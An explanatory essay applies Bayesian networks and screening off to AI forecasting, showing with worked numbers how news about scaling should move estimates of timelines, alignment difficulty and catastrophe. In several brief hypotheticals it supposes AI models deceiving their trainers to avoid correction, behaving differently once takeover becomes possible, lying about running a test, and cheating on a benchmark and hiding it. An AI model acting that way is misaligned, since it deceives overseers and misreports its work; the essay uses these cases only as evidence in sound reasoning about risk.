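# When one AI development should change several risk estimates: common causes and screening off

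## Background: when learning one thing should change several beliefs

People who forecast artificial intelligence usually estimate when transformative AI will arrive, how hard alignment will be, and how likely an existential catastrophe is. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss. One piece of news often changes all three estimates. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that computer scientists developed in the 1980s for reasoning with probabilities, can help us work out when it is rational to change the estimates together and when it is a mistake.

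Suppose a reader learns that a new model has solved most of a mathematics test on which earlier models scored close to zero. She now expects transformative AI sooner, thinks alignment will be harder and gives catastrophe a higher probability. If she drew three separate inferences, each needs its own justification, and the last two look hard to justify because the test did not cover alignment or catastrophe. A single inference would be enough if all three estimates depend on some further belief and the test result bears directly on that belief. In that case, a friend who was already certain about the further belief could read the same report and rationally leave all three estimates unchanged.

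### Credences, evidence and networks

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. A person who learns B and nothing else should change her credence in A from P(A) to P(A | B). The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation bears on a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. She multiplies her old odds on the claim by this ratio to get her new odds.

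The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical version, in which the food is tainted with probability 0.1. Tainted food makes each actor ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. If the manager hears that the leading lady is ill, the likelihood ratio for tainted food is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The manager's odds that the food was tainted rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a credence of about 0.47. Her credence that the leading man is ill also rises, from 0.17 to 0.43, though she has heard nothing about him. The state of the food is a latent variable, which means that the manager does not observe it and has to infer it.

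A Bayesian network represents such a situation as a graph. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a graph in which each node stands for a proposition or variable, each arrow stands for a direct dependency, and conditional probabilities give the strength of the dependencies. The arrows may not form a cycle. Each node has a table that lists the probability of each of its values given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl 2013, the online copy of a 1989 paper) states that the probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table. For the troupe, the probability that the food is tainted and both actors are ill is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064.

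### Fork, chain and collider

Two variables can be connected through a third in three ways, and the effect of learning the third variable's value depends on which way they are connected.

The troupe example is a fork, in which a middle node (the food) has arrows to two others (the actors' illnesses). While the manager is unsure about the food, one actor's illness is evidence of the other's. Once she knows whether the food was tainted, it no longer is. The leading man's probability of illness is then 0.8 if the food was tainted and 0.1 if it was fine, whether or not the leading lady is ill.

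*On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl 2013, dating from 1988) gives an example of a chain in which rain wets the pavement and the wet pavement makes a man called John slip. Rain is therefore evidence that he will slip, and a fall is evidence that it rained. But for someone who already knows the condition of the pavement, a weather report adds no information about whether John will slip. If a cover keeps the pavement dry, for example, rain won't make him fall. Learning the middle variable thus has the same effect in a chain as in a fork. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a fork and a chain running in either direction imply the same independences. Two people can therefore agree on every correlation between three variables and still disagree about which way the arrows run.

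A collider works the other way round, because learning about the middle node, or something further downstream, creates a connection that was not there before. In the example, a broken pipe could be a second cause of the wet pavement, so that two arrows meet head to head. Rain and broken pipes are unrelated, so news of one is ordinarily no evidence about the other. But if someone has seen that the pavement is wet and then learns that a pipe has burst, rain becomes less probable, because the pipe already accounts for the water. This is called explaining away. It also happens if she has not seen the pavement and knows only that somebody broke his leg on it, since the broken leg is evidence that the surface was wet.

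### The base diagram and how to read it

The beliefs of the reader of the mathematics result fit into a diagram with five variables. E is the observation, the AI development she learns of. S is the claim that scaling suffices, meaning that present deep learning methods need only more computing power, more data and larger networks to reach transformative AI. T is short timelines, here the claim that transformative AI arrives within ten years. D is hard alignment, the claim that making advanced AI pursue intended goals is hard however much time there is. C is the claim that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe.

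In the diagram, S is at the top with arrows to E, T and D, and T and D each have an arrow to C. If scaling suffices, striking results from larger models (E) are more probable than if the approach is about to stall. Timelines (T) are also probably shorter, because transformative AI doesn't require a missing discovery. The systems that people will have to align would then be large neural networks of a roughly familiar kind, which makes alignment either easier or harder (D). Short timelines leave less time to prepare, and hard alignment makes failure (C) more probable even with preparation.

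The diagram's missing arrows are strong assumptions about which variables do not directly affect each other. Without these assumptions, a full set of probabilities for five yes-or-no variables takes 31 separate numbers. The base diagram needs 11: one for S, two each for E, T and D, and four for C. Most of the disagreement is about the missing arrows.

Treating S as a cause is harmless for most purposes here, though it may seem odd because S is a standing fact about a technology (if it is a fact) and not an event. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a network that represents associations, which is enough for predictions, from one whose arrows have to be causal, which is needed to work out the effect of an intervention. An associational network is therefore enough for deciding what to believe after reading a report, but causal arrows are needed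 to judge whether a law that delayed transformative AI would make catastrophe less probable.

In larger diagrams it is easy to lose track of which variables bear on which. Pearl's rule for working this out is d-separation (the d is for "directional"). *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a University of California, Los Angeles blog about causal analysis, breaks it into pieces small enough to carry out with a pencil. To find out whether two variables are independent for a person who already knows certain other variables:

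1. List every path between the two variables. A path may run against the arrows, but it may not visit a node twice.
2. Go along each path and look at each middle node. If the path's arrows on both sides point into the node, it is a collider on that path. Otherwise it is the middle of a fork or a chain.
3. The middle of a fork or chain closes the path if the person knows its value. A collider closes the path unless she knows its value or the value of one of its descendants, the nodes that lie downstream of it along the arrows.
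4. A single closing node closes the whole path. If every path is closed, the two variables are independent given what she knows.

Two paths connect E and D. The short one is E ← S → D, and the long one is E ← S → T → C ← D. For the reader, who is unsure about S, the short path is open because S is the middle of a fork. The long path is closed because C is a collider and she knows neither C nor anything downstream of it. One open path is enough, so the test result can change her credence in hard alignment. Her friend is certain that scaling suffices. S is the middle of a fork on both paths, so his certainty about S closes both. It also closes every path from E to T and from E to C, since the only arrow at E comes from S. In the base diagram, the test result therefore gives him no reason to change any of the three estimates.

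The collider at C matters because people suppose an existential catastrophe for the sake of argument, even though nobody will observe one and then revise a forecast. If someone certain of S supposes that the catastrophe has happened, she opens the path between T and D. Within that supposition, learning that alignment was easy would normally make short timelines more probable. It would be a mistake to carry that connection back into her ordinary beliefs, which don't assume a catastrophe.

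If every path between two variables is closed, they are independent whatever numbers go into the tables. Geiger and Pearl attribute the 1986 proof of this to Thomas Verma, and themselves prove that d-separation finds every independence that follows from the structure of the graph. An open path means only that the variables may be dependent. More formally, Hammond and colleagues say that the variables are dependent in at least one set of tables that fits the graph. Suppose that S makes short timelines more probable and hard alignment less probable. A result that favours S then raises T and lowers D, and the two effects on C might cancel exactly, so that the reader changes the estimates for T and D but not the one for C. This would take a coincidence in the numbers, but the graph allows it.

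### Screening off

The relation between S, E and D has an older name. Reichenbach died in 1953, and his wife Maria edited his unfinished book *The Direction of Time* for publication in 1956. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, trace the term "screening off" to that book and give its exact definition. In the letters of the base diagram, S screens off E from D if and only if

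P(D | S, E) = P(D | S) and P(D | not-S, E) = P(D | not-S).

Anyone who is certain that scaling suffices, or certain that it does not, should find E irrelevant to D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a barometer. A falling barometer reading is evidence of a storm only because a drop in air pressure produces both. When the pressure drops, a storm is equally probable whether the barometer works or is stuck. In the base diagram, a benchmark result corresponds to the barometer reading, and S corresponds to the air pressure.

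Reichenbach used the idea in a theory of causation. His Common Cause Principle holds that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, then an earlier common cause makes each of them more probable and screens off one from the other. The principle is a claim about the world, and the encyclopedia entry assumes objective probabilities when stating it. Only the algebra also applies to credences, because a person can connect two beliefs in her mind without any common cause in the world.

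The algebra is worth having, though. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that a formula in Reichenbach's book is equivalent to the following, which holds whenever S screens off E from D:

P(D | E) − P(D | not-E) = [P(S | E) − P(S | not-E)] × [P(D | S) − P(D | not-S)].

The left side is the difference that E makes to D. The right side is the difference that E makes to S, multiplied by the difference that S makes to D. We can check this with the troupe. The leading man's probability of illness is 0.43 if the leading lady is ill and 0.12 if she is well, a difference of 0.31. Her illness makes a difference of 0.45 to the probability of tainted food, and tainted food makes a difference of 0.7 to his probability of illness. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.7 also gives about 0.31.

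Whether the mathematics result should raise or lower D depends on the signs of the two factors. The arrows don't show these signs, so two people can share the base diagram and move D in opposite directions. The link from the result to D is also no stronger than either of its parts, because each factor is at most 1 in size. Even a spectacular result therefore cannot move D further than learning that scaling suffices would.

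The link between E and D weakens as a person becomes surer whether S is true, and it disappears only at certainty. In Reichenbach's original version of the formula, the strength of the correlation between E and D is a product that includes P(S) × (1 − P(S)). That factor is 0.25 for someone who gives S a credence of one half, and 0.0475, less than a fifth as much, at a credence of 0.95. Strictly, S screens off E from D only for people who know whether S is true, and hardly anyone does. But someone who is nearly sure should react to most news about scaling almost as little as someone who knows.

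The formula also makes it easier to spot when the same news is counted twice. Our reader raises D because the test result favours S. Suppose she then notices how much her timelines have shortened and raises D again for that reason. If T bears on D only through S, as in the base diagram, the second increase is unjustified. She made one inference, from E to S, and the changes in T, D and C all follow from it.

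### Two questions that are easy to run together

Whether the base diagram is right is a separate question. Much of the argument depends on whether S screens off E from the other beliefs and whether S screens off T from D.

The question about E is whether someone who has made up her mind about scaling can ignore a given report when she thinks about alignment and catastrophe. T and D raise a separate question, which is whether a change in one of these beliefs should change the other. If she is certain of S and then shortens her timelines for a reason unrelated to scaling, such as governments deciding to pay for far more computing power, should she also change her mind about how hard alignment is?

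Certainty about scaling (S) may make timelines (T) and alignment difficulty (D) independent, and it may make the observation (E) irrelevant to difficulty, but an argument for one of these conclusions does not establish the other. Suppose the base diagram gains another variable with arrows to both T and D. For a person certain of S, the path between T and D through the new variable stays open, so S no longer screens off one from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that two effects remain correlated, even given one common cause, if they have another. E still has only the arrow from S, so S still screens it off from every other variable. Now remove the new variable and suppose instead that E is a result about alignment, such as an experiment in which a standard training method fails to stop a model from deceiving its users. Such a result depends on D as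 well as on S, which adds an arrow from D to E. E is then relevant to D even for a person certain of S, but T and D are still independent given S because every path between them is closed.

This applies to beliefs that are correlated because they share evidence or a cause, not because one logically entails the other. "Transformative AI arrives within five years" entails "transformative AI arrives within ten years", and learning about S does not make the two claims independent. In the encyclopedia's example, a dart thrown at random that lands in the inner of two concentric circles has also landed in the outer one, and the throw that caused both events does not screen off one from the other.

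The wording of D matters for a similar reason. Many people who call alignment hard mean its practical difficulty, or how hard it is to achieve in the time available. Practical difficulty would depend on T by definition, even for someone who knew everything about scaling. D leaves out time because otherwise the definition would already settle whether short timelines and hard alignment are related once S is certain.

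## The view that one shared cause links the estimates

Most AI news is about capabilities, such as a model passing an exam, writing a working program, or failing at something its developers expected it to do. People who hold the shared-cause view think this news matters for alignment and catastrophe mainly because it is evidence about S, the claim that scaling suffices. To revise her estimates, the reader of the mathematics result needs only her existing opinions about what would probably happen if scaling suffices and if it doesn't. She doesn't need a theory of how a test score could affect humanity's survival.

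### Why scaling would bear on timelines and alignment

The arrow from S to T is the less controversial one. If present methods suffice, most of the remaining work is engineering and buying computing power, whereas nobody can predict when a missing discovery will be made. Some researchers say the success of large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, is the only good reason to expect transformative AI within a few years. They think a clear failure of scaling would remove most of the case for short timelines. Others would still give short timelines a fair probability, because experiments that use about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime have become cheap, and because a new method could build on language models. Some of them put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at about one in five if current progress stalls. The two groups disagree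 about how much S matters to T, but both think S makes short timelines more probable.

Researchers disagree even about whether D should rise or fall. Since at least 2016, some alignment researchers have argued that their field should concentrate on systems built from known methods. Part of their argument links S to T. If human-level AI needs no new ideas about intelligence, it could arrive within ten or twenty years, and if it arrives that soon, known methods probably produced it. Another part of the argument is encouraging about alignment. Researchers can already describe roughly what such a system would look like, so they can start on the problem now, and most of what they would learn while building the system wouldn't change the problem much. But they admit that nobody knows how to use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, to make the system do what people want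 and not just score well on a reward that is easy to calculate. Some of their colleagues think that aligning such systems is probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Anyone who agrees with them should raise D on learning that scaling suffices.

A related argument is based on how deep learning works. Developers run a search that adjusts the connections in a network until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand little about how the resulting network achieves that performance. A model would perform well in training if its goal were to help its users, but also if it wanted only their approval, or if it had some unrelated goal and behaved well because it expected its trainers to correct it otherwise. Developers can't tell from good performance alone which of these the search has found. If scaling suffices, this kind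 of search will produce the most powerful systems, which is a reason to think alignment is harder given S.

Other researchers expect a different paradigm, or basic approach to building AI, and think it would be more dangerous than the present one. Today's language models have learned largely from human writing, and developers have had years to study how they go wrong. A more efficient successor might learn from little human writing, and developers' current methods for controlling models might not work on it. On this view, D is higher if scaling does not suffice, so evidence that scaling suffices is mildly good news for alignment.

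The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the whole inference in a comment under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an online post about a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Barak expects AI to become more capable gradually, with many stages between today's privacy leaks and a failure that kills everybody. If the most dangerous systems are scaled-up versions of current ones, he argues, researchers can find out at each stage which alignment methods keep working as models grow. If he is wrong about scaling, he says, people should expect longer timelines and "consider development of the current paradigm less risky". He thus changes his estimates of both timing and risk for a single reason, as one should under the base diagram.

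Barak's opponents in the discussion dispute the link between S and D. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and the period when it would succeed if it tried. The objectors say gradual progress doesn't remove this gap, because researchers can test their methods only on systems that have no realistic chance of taking over, and a system may behave differently once it has one. One participant replies that a new environment need not differ in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Barak doesn't predict that developers will succeed, but he predicts that if they fail, they will fail many times first, with failures of growing size. The two sides mainly disagree about how much developers can learn about strong systems from the failures of weak ones. The objectors could accept every arrow in the base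 diagram and still give D a higher probability than Barak does in the case where scaling suffices.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the reader gives S a credence of 0.5 before she reads about the mathematics test. She gives short timelines a probability of 0.8 if scaling suffices and 0.2 if it doesn't. She gives hard alignment a probability of 0.4 if scaling suffices and 0.6 if it doesn't, so she is among those who fear a new paradigm more than the present one. She thinks the test result is three times as likely if scaling suffices as if it doesn't.

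The likelihood ratio of 3 takes her odds on S from 1:1 to 3:1, a credence of 0.75. Her new credence in T is an average of 0.8 and 0.2 weighted by her new credence in S:

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

It was 0.50 before the report. The same calculation for D gives 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45, also down from 0.50. She now expects transformative AI sooner and thinks alignment is a little easier.

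Catastrophe depends on both. She gives it a probability of 0.5 if timelines are short and alignment is hard, 0.1 if only timelines are short, 0.3 if only alignment is hard, and 0.05 if neither is the case. If scaling suffices, short timelines and hard alignment occur together with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, since the base diagram makes them independent once S is fixed. Short timelines occur alone with probability 0.48, hard alignment alone with 0.08, and neither with 0.12. The probability of catastrophe given S is therefore

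0.32 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.238.

If scaling doesn't suffice, the same steps give 0.228. Her credence in C was halfway between the two figures, at 0.233, and the test result raises it to 0.2355. The result changed her estimate of catastrophe by only 0.25 percentage points, although it changed her timelines by 15.

She learned something about catastrophe even though her total estimate of it barely moved. The combination of short timelines and hard alignment rose from 0.22 to 0.27, although hard alignment as a whole became less probable. Hard alignment with plenty of time fell from 0.28 to 0.18. The effects of these changes on the total nearly cancel, but more of the risk now lies in the near future, which matters to someone deciding what to do about it.

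If the reader instead worries about deep learning in particular, she swaps the two values for D, giving hard alignment a probability of 0.6 if scaling suffices and 0.4 if it doesn't. Everything else stays the same, including the test result.

| | If S is true | If S is false | Before E | After E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | | | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| D, first version | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
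| C, first version | 0.238 | 0.228 | 0.233 | 0.2355 |
| D, values swapped | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C, values swapped | 0.312 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 0.277 |

Her probability of catastrophe now rises by 3.5 percentage points, fourteen times as much as before. If she thought S irrelevant to alignment and gave D a probability of 0.5 either way, it would rise by about 1.9 points. All three versions of the reader accept the same diagram, read the same report and change their timelines by the same amount. Two people may therefore disagree about how alarming a benchmark result is even though they agree about the benchmark itself.

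### How the link disappears

Suppose, in the first version, that the reader becomes certain of T without learning anything else. Short timelines are four times as probable if scaling suffices as if it doesn't, so her credence in S rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and her credence in D falls from 0.50 to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. D falls because short timelines are evidence that AI will be of a kind she already considered easier to align, not because they make alignment easier. If she had shortened her timelines for a reason unrelated to S, such as a government's decision to pay for more computing power, she would have had no reason to change her credence in D.

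Her friend is certain that scaling suffices and otherwise shares her opinions. He gives D a probability of 0.40, which doesn't change if he learns E, T, or both. Learning E also leaves his probability for T at 0.8 and for C at 0.238. Learning whether T is true would still change his probability for C, since short timelines directly affect the risk of catastrophe. The same pattern holds, with different numbers, for a second friend who is certain that scaling won't suffice. His probability for D stays at 0.60.

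A third friend is nearly certain of S, with a credence of 0.95, and the same test result raises that to about 0.983. His credence in T rises from 0.77 to 0.79, and his credence in D falls from 0.41 to 0.403. His timelines move by 2 points, compared with 15 for the reader.

Repeated results have a similar effect on the reader herself. Suppose she learns of a second result with a likelihood ratio of 3 and then a third, all independent once S is fixed. Her credence in S rises from 0.75 to 0.90 and then to 0.96, while her credence in T rises from 0.65 to 0.74 and then to 0.78. The third result therefore shortens her timelines about a quarter as much as the first did. If the tests closely resemble each other, or if one training run produced all three results, the results aren't independent given S and she should update even less. After many successes, another can leave her estimates almost unchanged,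 which an observer might easily mistake for complacency.

### The rule behind the numbers

All these calculations are instances of one rule. Before the report, the reader's credence in short timelines is

P(T) = P(T | S) × P(S) + P(T | not-S) × [1 − P(S)].

After it, she should replace P(S) with P(S | E). She can keep the old values of P(T | S) and P(T | not-S), because S screens off E from T. Subtracting the old credence from the new one gives the product rule:

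P(T | E) − P(T) = [P(T | S) − P(T | not-S)] × [P(S | E) − P(S)].

The change in T is the difference that S makes to T, multiplied by the change in S, which in the example is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. For D it is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05, and for C it is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The formula that Atkinson and Peijnenburg traced to Reichenbach has the same form but compares a person who learns E with one who learns not-E. The product rule compares the reader's estimates before and after the report, which is usually the comparison people want when news arrives.

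The rule gives a quick check on whether someone has overreacted. Only the change in S depends on the news, and that change has to be the same for every estimate. If someone claims that a result raised her credence in T by 0.15 and changed D by 0.2, then S would have to make a larger difference to D than to T. She may believe that, but she should be able to give a reason for it.

The rule also limits how far the news can move her estimates. A report that affects them only through S cannot take T above 0.8 or below 0.2. In the first version of the example, such a report must leave C between 0.228 and 0.238. If someone with these opinions says after a benchmark result that catastrophe has become twice as probable, she has either changed her mind about something other than S or made a mistake.

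People often change their credence in S without being able to say exactly what they learned. The reader might spend a week working with a new model and come away more impressed by what larger networks can do. She can't write down the probability of that experience if scaling suffices and its probability if scaling doesn't, so she has no likelihood ratio to apply. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in the 1960s. A person who glimpses a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain of anything. Jeffrey's rule takes her new credence as the starting point and carries it through to her other beliefs. With S in place of the colour of the cloth, and "new" for her credences after the week with the model, it gives

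P_new(T) = P(T | S) × P_new(S) + P(T | not-S) × P_new(not-S).

If she ends the week at 0.75 for S, her estimates for T and D move to 0.65 and 0.45, the same values as after the test result. The product rule therefore holds for vague impressions as well as precise reports.

Jeffrey's rule applies only if the experience leaves P(T | S) and P(T | not-S) unchanged, and likewise for any other belief she wants to update. This condition, called rigidity, is screening off applied to an experience that she can't put into words. Suppose that during the week the model also lied to her about whether it had run a test. That might change her opinion about how hard alignment would be even if scaling suffices, and she could no longer work out D from her new credence in S alone. The rule keeps her other estimates consistent with her new credence in S, but it can't show whether 0.75 was a sensible credence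 or whether she has raised S twice for the same impression.

### When support passes along a chain

On the shared-cause view, the test result supports S and S supports short timelines, so the result supports short timelines. Philosophers of science say that an observation supports a claim, in the sense used here, if it makes the claim more probable. Support of this kind doesn't always pass along a chain. The inference looks safe because logical entailment does pass along a chain, so if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

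Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (2012), gives a counterexample with a card drawn from an ordinary pack. Learning that the card is a heart makes it more probable that the card is red, and learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart rules out its being a diamond. Roche and Shogenji give another example in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*. Being an academic philosopher makes a person more likely to have a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes her more likely to be well paid, but it doesn't follow that being an academic philosopher makes her more likely to be well paid.

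The same thing can happen with AI news. Suppose we take the first version of the worked example and lower the probability of hard alignment given S from 0.40 to 0.35. The test result still raises short timelines from 0.50 to 0.65, and short timelines still support catastrophe, since learning T would raise C from 0.224 to 0.26. But the test result lowers C from 0.224 to 0.222. The result points to earlier transformative AI, but also to a kind of AI that the reader considers easier to align, and with these numbers the second effect is slightly larger. If she raised C because the result makes short timelines more probable and short timelines go with catastrophe, she would move it in the wrong direction.

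Tomoji Shogenji found what has to be true for such a chain to hold. In *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) he proved that support passes from the evidence to the final claim whenever the middle claim screens off one from the other. As Roche sets it out, the proof comes down to a formula that is the product rule in a different form:

P(T | E) − P(T) = [P(T | S) − P(T)] × [P(S | E) − P(S)] / [1 − P(S)].

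If E supports S and S supports T, both brackets on the right are positive, so the left side is too. The worked example gives 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.15, as before.

The condition fails for the cards, because a person who knows that the card is red still learns a lot from hearing that it is a heart. It also fails for the argument that ran from the test result through short timelines to catastrophe. T doesn't screen off E from C, since E also affects C through S and D. In the base diagram, S screens off E from everything else, so it is better to update S first and work out each estimate from there. Going through T can give the wrong size for a change even when it gets the direction right. With the original value of 0.40, the probability of C is 0.086 higher if timelines are short than if they aren't. Multiplying that by the 0.15 rise in T would imply that the test result raises the probability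 of catastrophe by 0.013, which is five times the correct figure.

Exact screening off is a lot to ask of real evidence. Roche proved that a weaker condition is enough. E may still bear on the final claim once S is fixed, so long as it doesn't count against that claim:

P(T | S, E) ≥ P(T | S) and P(T | not-S, E) ≥ P(T | not-S).

In one of his examples, a reliable daughter reports that the neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. If it is a Ferrari, her report adds nothing to the probability that it is a sports car. If it isn't, the report still makes a sports car more probable, because she must have seen something she could mistake for a Ferrari. The mathematics result could work in the same way. Even if scaling doesn't suffice, a model that good at mathematics might help researchers find the missing idea sooner. If the result raises P(T | not-S) from 0.2 to 0.3 for that reason, the reader's credence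 in T becomes 0.675 instead of 0.65. The base diagram is then not quite right, because E bears on T by a second route, but the reader can be sure that the result supports short timelines without first working out how large the extra effect is.

She has no such assurance if the extra effect goes the other way. In the first version of the example, S makes hard alignment (D) less probable, so the test result counts against D. Suppose the report adds that the model cheated on part of the test and hid it, which raises the probability of D to 0.5 if scaling suffices and to 0.7 if it doesn't. If her credence in S still goes to 0.75, her credence in D rises to 0.55, whereas the base diagram would have lowered it to 0.45. In the version with the two values for D swapped, S supports D and the cheating adds to that support, so Roche's condition is met and D must rise. He also shows that some chains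 hold without meeting the condition, so a chain that fails it has to be calculated separately.

### Why the effect shrinks on the way

When S does screen off E from the other beliefs, the support also weakens with each step. Roche and Shogenji proved in *Dwindling Confirmation* (2014) that if E supports S, S supports T, and S screens off E from T, then E supports T less strongly than it supports S. The theorem excludes cases where one claim entails the next.

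Philosophers have never agreed on how to measure support, but the support shrinks on any measure that meets a modest requirement, which Roche and Shogenji call the Weak Law of Likelihood. Suppose the evidence is more probable if hypothesis H is true than if a rival hypothesis is true, and less probable if H is false than if the rival is false. Under this law, the evidence must then support H more strongly than it supports the rival. All thirteen measures that Roche and Shogenji list meet the requirement, including the likelihood ratio and the difference between the new and old probabilities.

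In the worked example, the test result has a likelihood ratio of 3 for S. For T the ratio is only 1.86, since the odds go from 1:1 to 65:35. In the version where S supports hard alignment, the probability of D rises from 0.50 to 0.55, a ratio of 1.22. The result is therefore strong evidence about scaling, fairly weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, and very weak evidence about how hard it will be to align.

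One of the thirteen measures makes the shrinking easy to calculate. When evidence supports a claim, this measure is the fraction of the distance from the claim's prior probability to 1 that the evidence covers. The test result raises S from 0.5 to 0.75, which is half of the distance, so the value is 0.5. Learning S would raise T from 0.5 to 0.8, for a value of 0.6. Roche and Shogenji show that when the middle claim screens off the others from each other, the value for the whole chain is the product of the values for its parts. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the test result does move T three tenths of the way from 0.5 to 1.

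The theorem doesn't determine how much support is lost, which may be a little at each step or nearly all of it at once. Using a measure that divides the new probability by the old one, Roche and Shogenji find cases in which each link has a value of about 100,000 but the whole chain has a value of only about 1.01. The theorem also doesn't hold for every chain that transmits support. Under Roche's weaker condition, the evidence may support the last claim as strongly as the middle one, or more strongly, because it can also bear on the last claim in a way that doesn't depend on the middle one. For example, a report that a record-breaking model deceived its developers could easily be stronger evidence about alignment than about scaling. Someone who thinks an ordinary benchmark result has more to do with catastrophe than with scaling is assuming a separate connection of this kind and should be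 able to say what it is.

Most people's chains are longer than the example suggests, because they read about the test instead of seeing it. Shogenji pointed out that screening off usually holds for testimony, since a person who knows whether an event happened learns little more from hearing somebody say that it did. So each report of a report weakens the evidence again. Suppose the result itself had a probability of 0.6 if scaling suffices and 0.2 if it doesn't, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3. A news site announces such a result with probability 0.9 if a model has achieved it and 0.1 if none has. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 for S. The reader's probabilities should move to 0.69 for S and 0.61 for T, where the result itself would have justified 0.75 and 0.65.

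Shogenji allowed for exceptions, and Roche discusses one of them. If the Dalai Lama says in Hindi that he lives in India, his statement is evidence that he speaks Hindi, even to someone who already knows where he lives. How a laboratory reports a result can be evidence of the same kind. If it announces a record score and, in the same document, declines to release the model because of safety test results, the document is evidence about alignment even to someone who already knew the score.

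Another common mistake is to reason from a claim as if it were certain once it becomes probable enough. Roche and Shogenji asked whether evidence that pushes one claim over a probability threshold must also push the next claim in the chain over it. They found that it need not, even if the middle claim meets Roche's condition. In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.7, the test result raises S from 0.5 to 0.75. Learning S for certain would raise T from 0.5 to 0.8, but the test result raises T only to 0.65. A reader who accepts that scaling suffices, and then adopts the timelines she would have if it were certain, puts T 15 percentage points too high. In the version where S makes alignment harder, she would also put catastrophe at 0.312 when the evidence justifies 0.277.

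### When the news is bad for scaling

Disappointing results need separate treatment, because a chain of negative evidence doesn't work like a chain of support. Atkinson and Peijnenburg, in *Transitivity and partial screening off* (2013), point out that disconfirmation, the lowering of a claim's probability, is not transitive under screening off. If E counts against S and S counts against D, it doesn't follow that E counts against D. By the product rule, the fall in S's probability is multiplied by a negative difference, so D's probability rises. They also study a looser condition, partial screening off, which covers two separate kinds of case. In one, only disconfirmation passes along the chain, and in the other, only support does.

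Suppose a much larger model turns out hardly better than the last one, and that this is three times as likely if scaling doesn't suffice as if it does. In the first version of the example, the reader's credence in S falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Her credence in short timelines falls from 0.50 to 0.35, but her credence in hard alignment rises from 0.50 to 0.55, because she now thinks transformative AI is more likely to come from a paradigm she expects to be harder to align. People who feel relieved at a disappointing model usually have timelines in mind. On these numbers, they are right to be relieved about timelines but not about alignment.

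Her credence in catastrophe barely changes, falling from 0.233 to 0.2305. This is consistent with Barak's remark that a failure of scaling should make the current paradigm seem less risky, because he was talking about the risk from one way of building AI, and C covers all of them. Suppose that any catastrophe comes from present methods if scaling suffices and from some other method if it doesn't. The reader's credence in a catastrophe from present methods then falls by half, from 0.119 to about 0.06, while her credence in a catastrophe from another method rises from 0.114 to 0.171. If she instead thinks deep learning is especially hard to align, the same disappointment lowers her credence in both T and D, and her credence in catastrophe falls from 0.242 to 0.207.

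## The view that shorter timelines raise the risk directly

The friend who is certain that scaling suffices learns nothing about whether alignment is hard when he hears that timelines are short, but his probability of catastrophe (C) should still rise from 0.238 to 0.26. Some people think this remaining link between timelines and catastrophe is the main reason timelines matter. They think early arrival is dangerous regardless of what it implies about the technology, because researchers will have done less work, the public will have seen fewer alarming failures, and slow institutions will have had less time to react.

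The friend's figures come from the base numbers. He gives hard alignment a probability of 0.4, so his probability for C is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 if timelines are short and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15 if they are long. The news raises his probability for C by only 2.2 percentage points because he already gave short timelines a probability of 0.8. If he learned instead that timelines were long, it would fall by 8.8 points.

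The base diagram already has an arrow from T to C, so people who stress the direct effect can keep it, but they attribute more of the connection to that arrow than supporters of the shared-cause view do. The direct effect matters most for news that changes timelines but provides little evidence about scaling. Suppose a government decides, for purely political reasons, to pay for far more computing power. The reader of the mathematics result raises her probability of short timelines from 0.8 to 0.9 if scaling suffices, and from 0.2 to 0.4 if it doesn't. Her credence in T rises from 0.50 to 0.65, as it did after the test result, while S and D both stay at 0.50. But her credence in C rises from 0.233 to 0.2525, nearly eight times as much as it rose after the test result. The increases differ because the test result was also evidence for a kind of AI that she considers easier to align, while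 the spending decision only reduces the time available.

### Hard alignment and practical difficulty

Shorter timelines increase the practical difficulty of alignment, but they don't increase D, which is defined without regard to time. A more detailed diagram would add practical difficulty as a variable, with arrows to it from T and D and an arrow from it to C.

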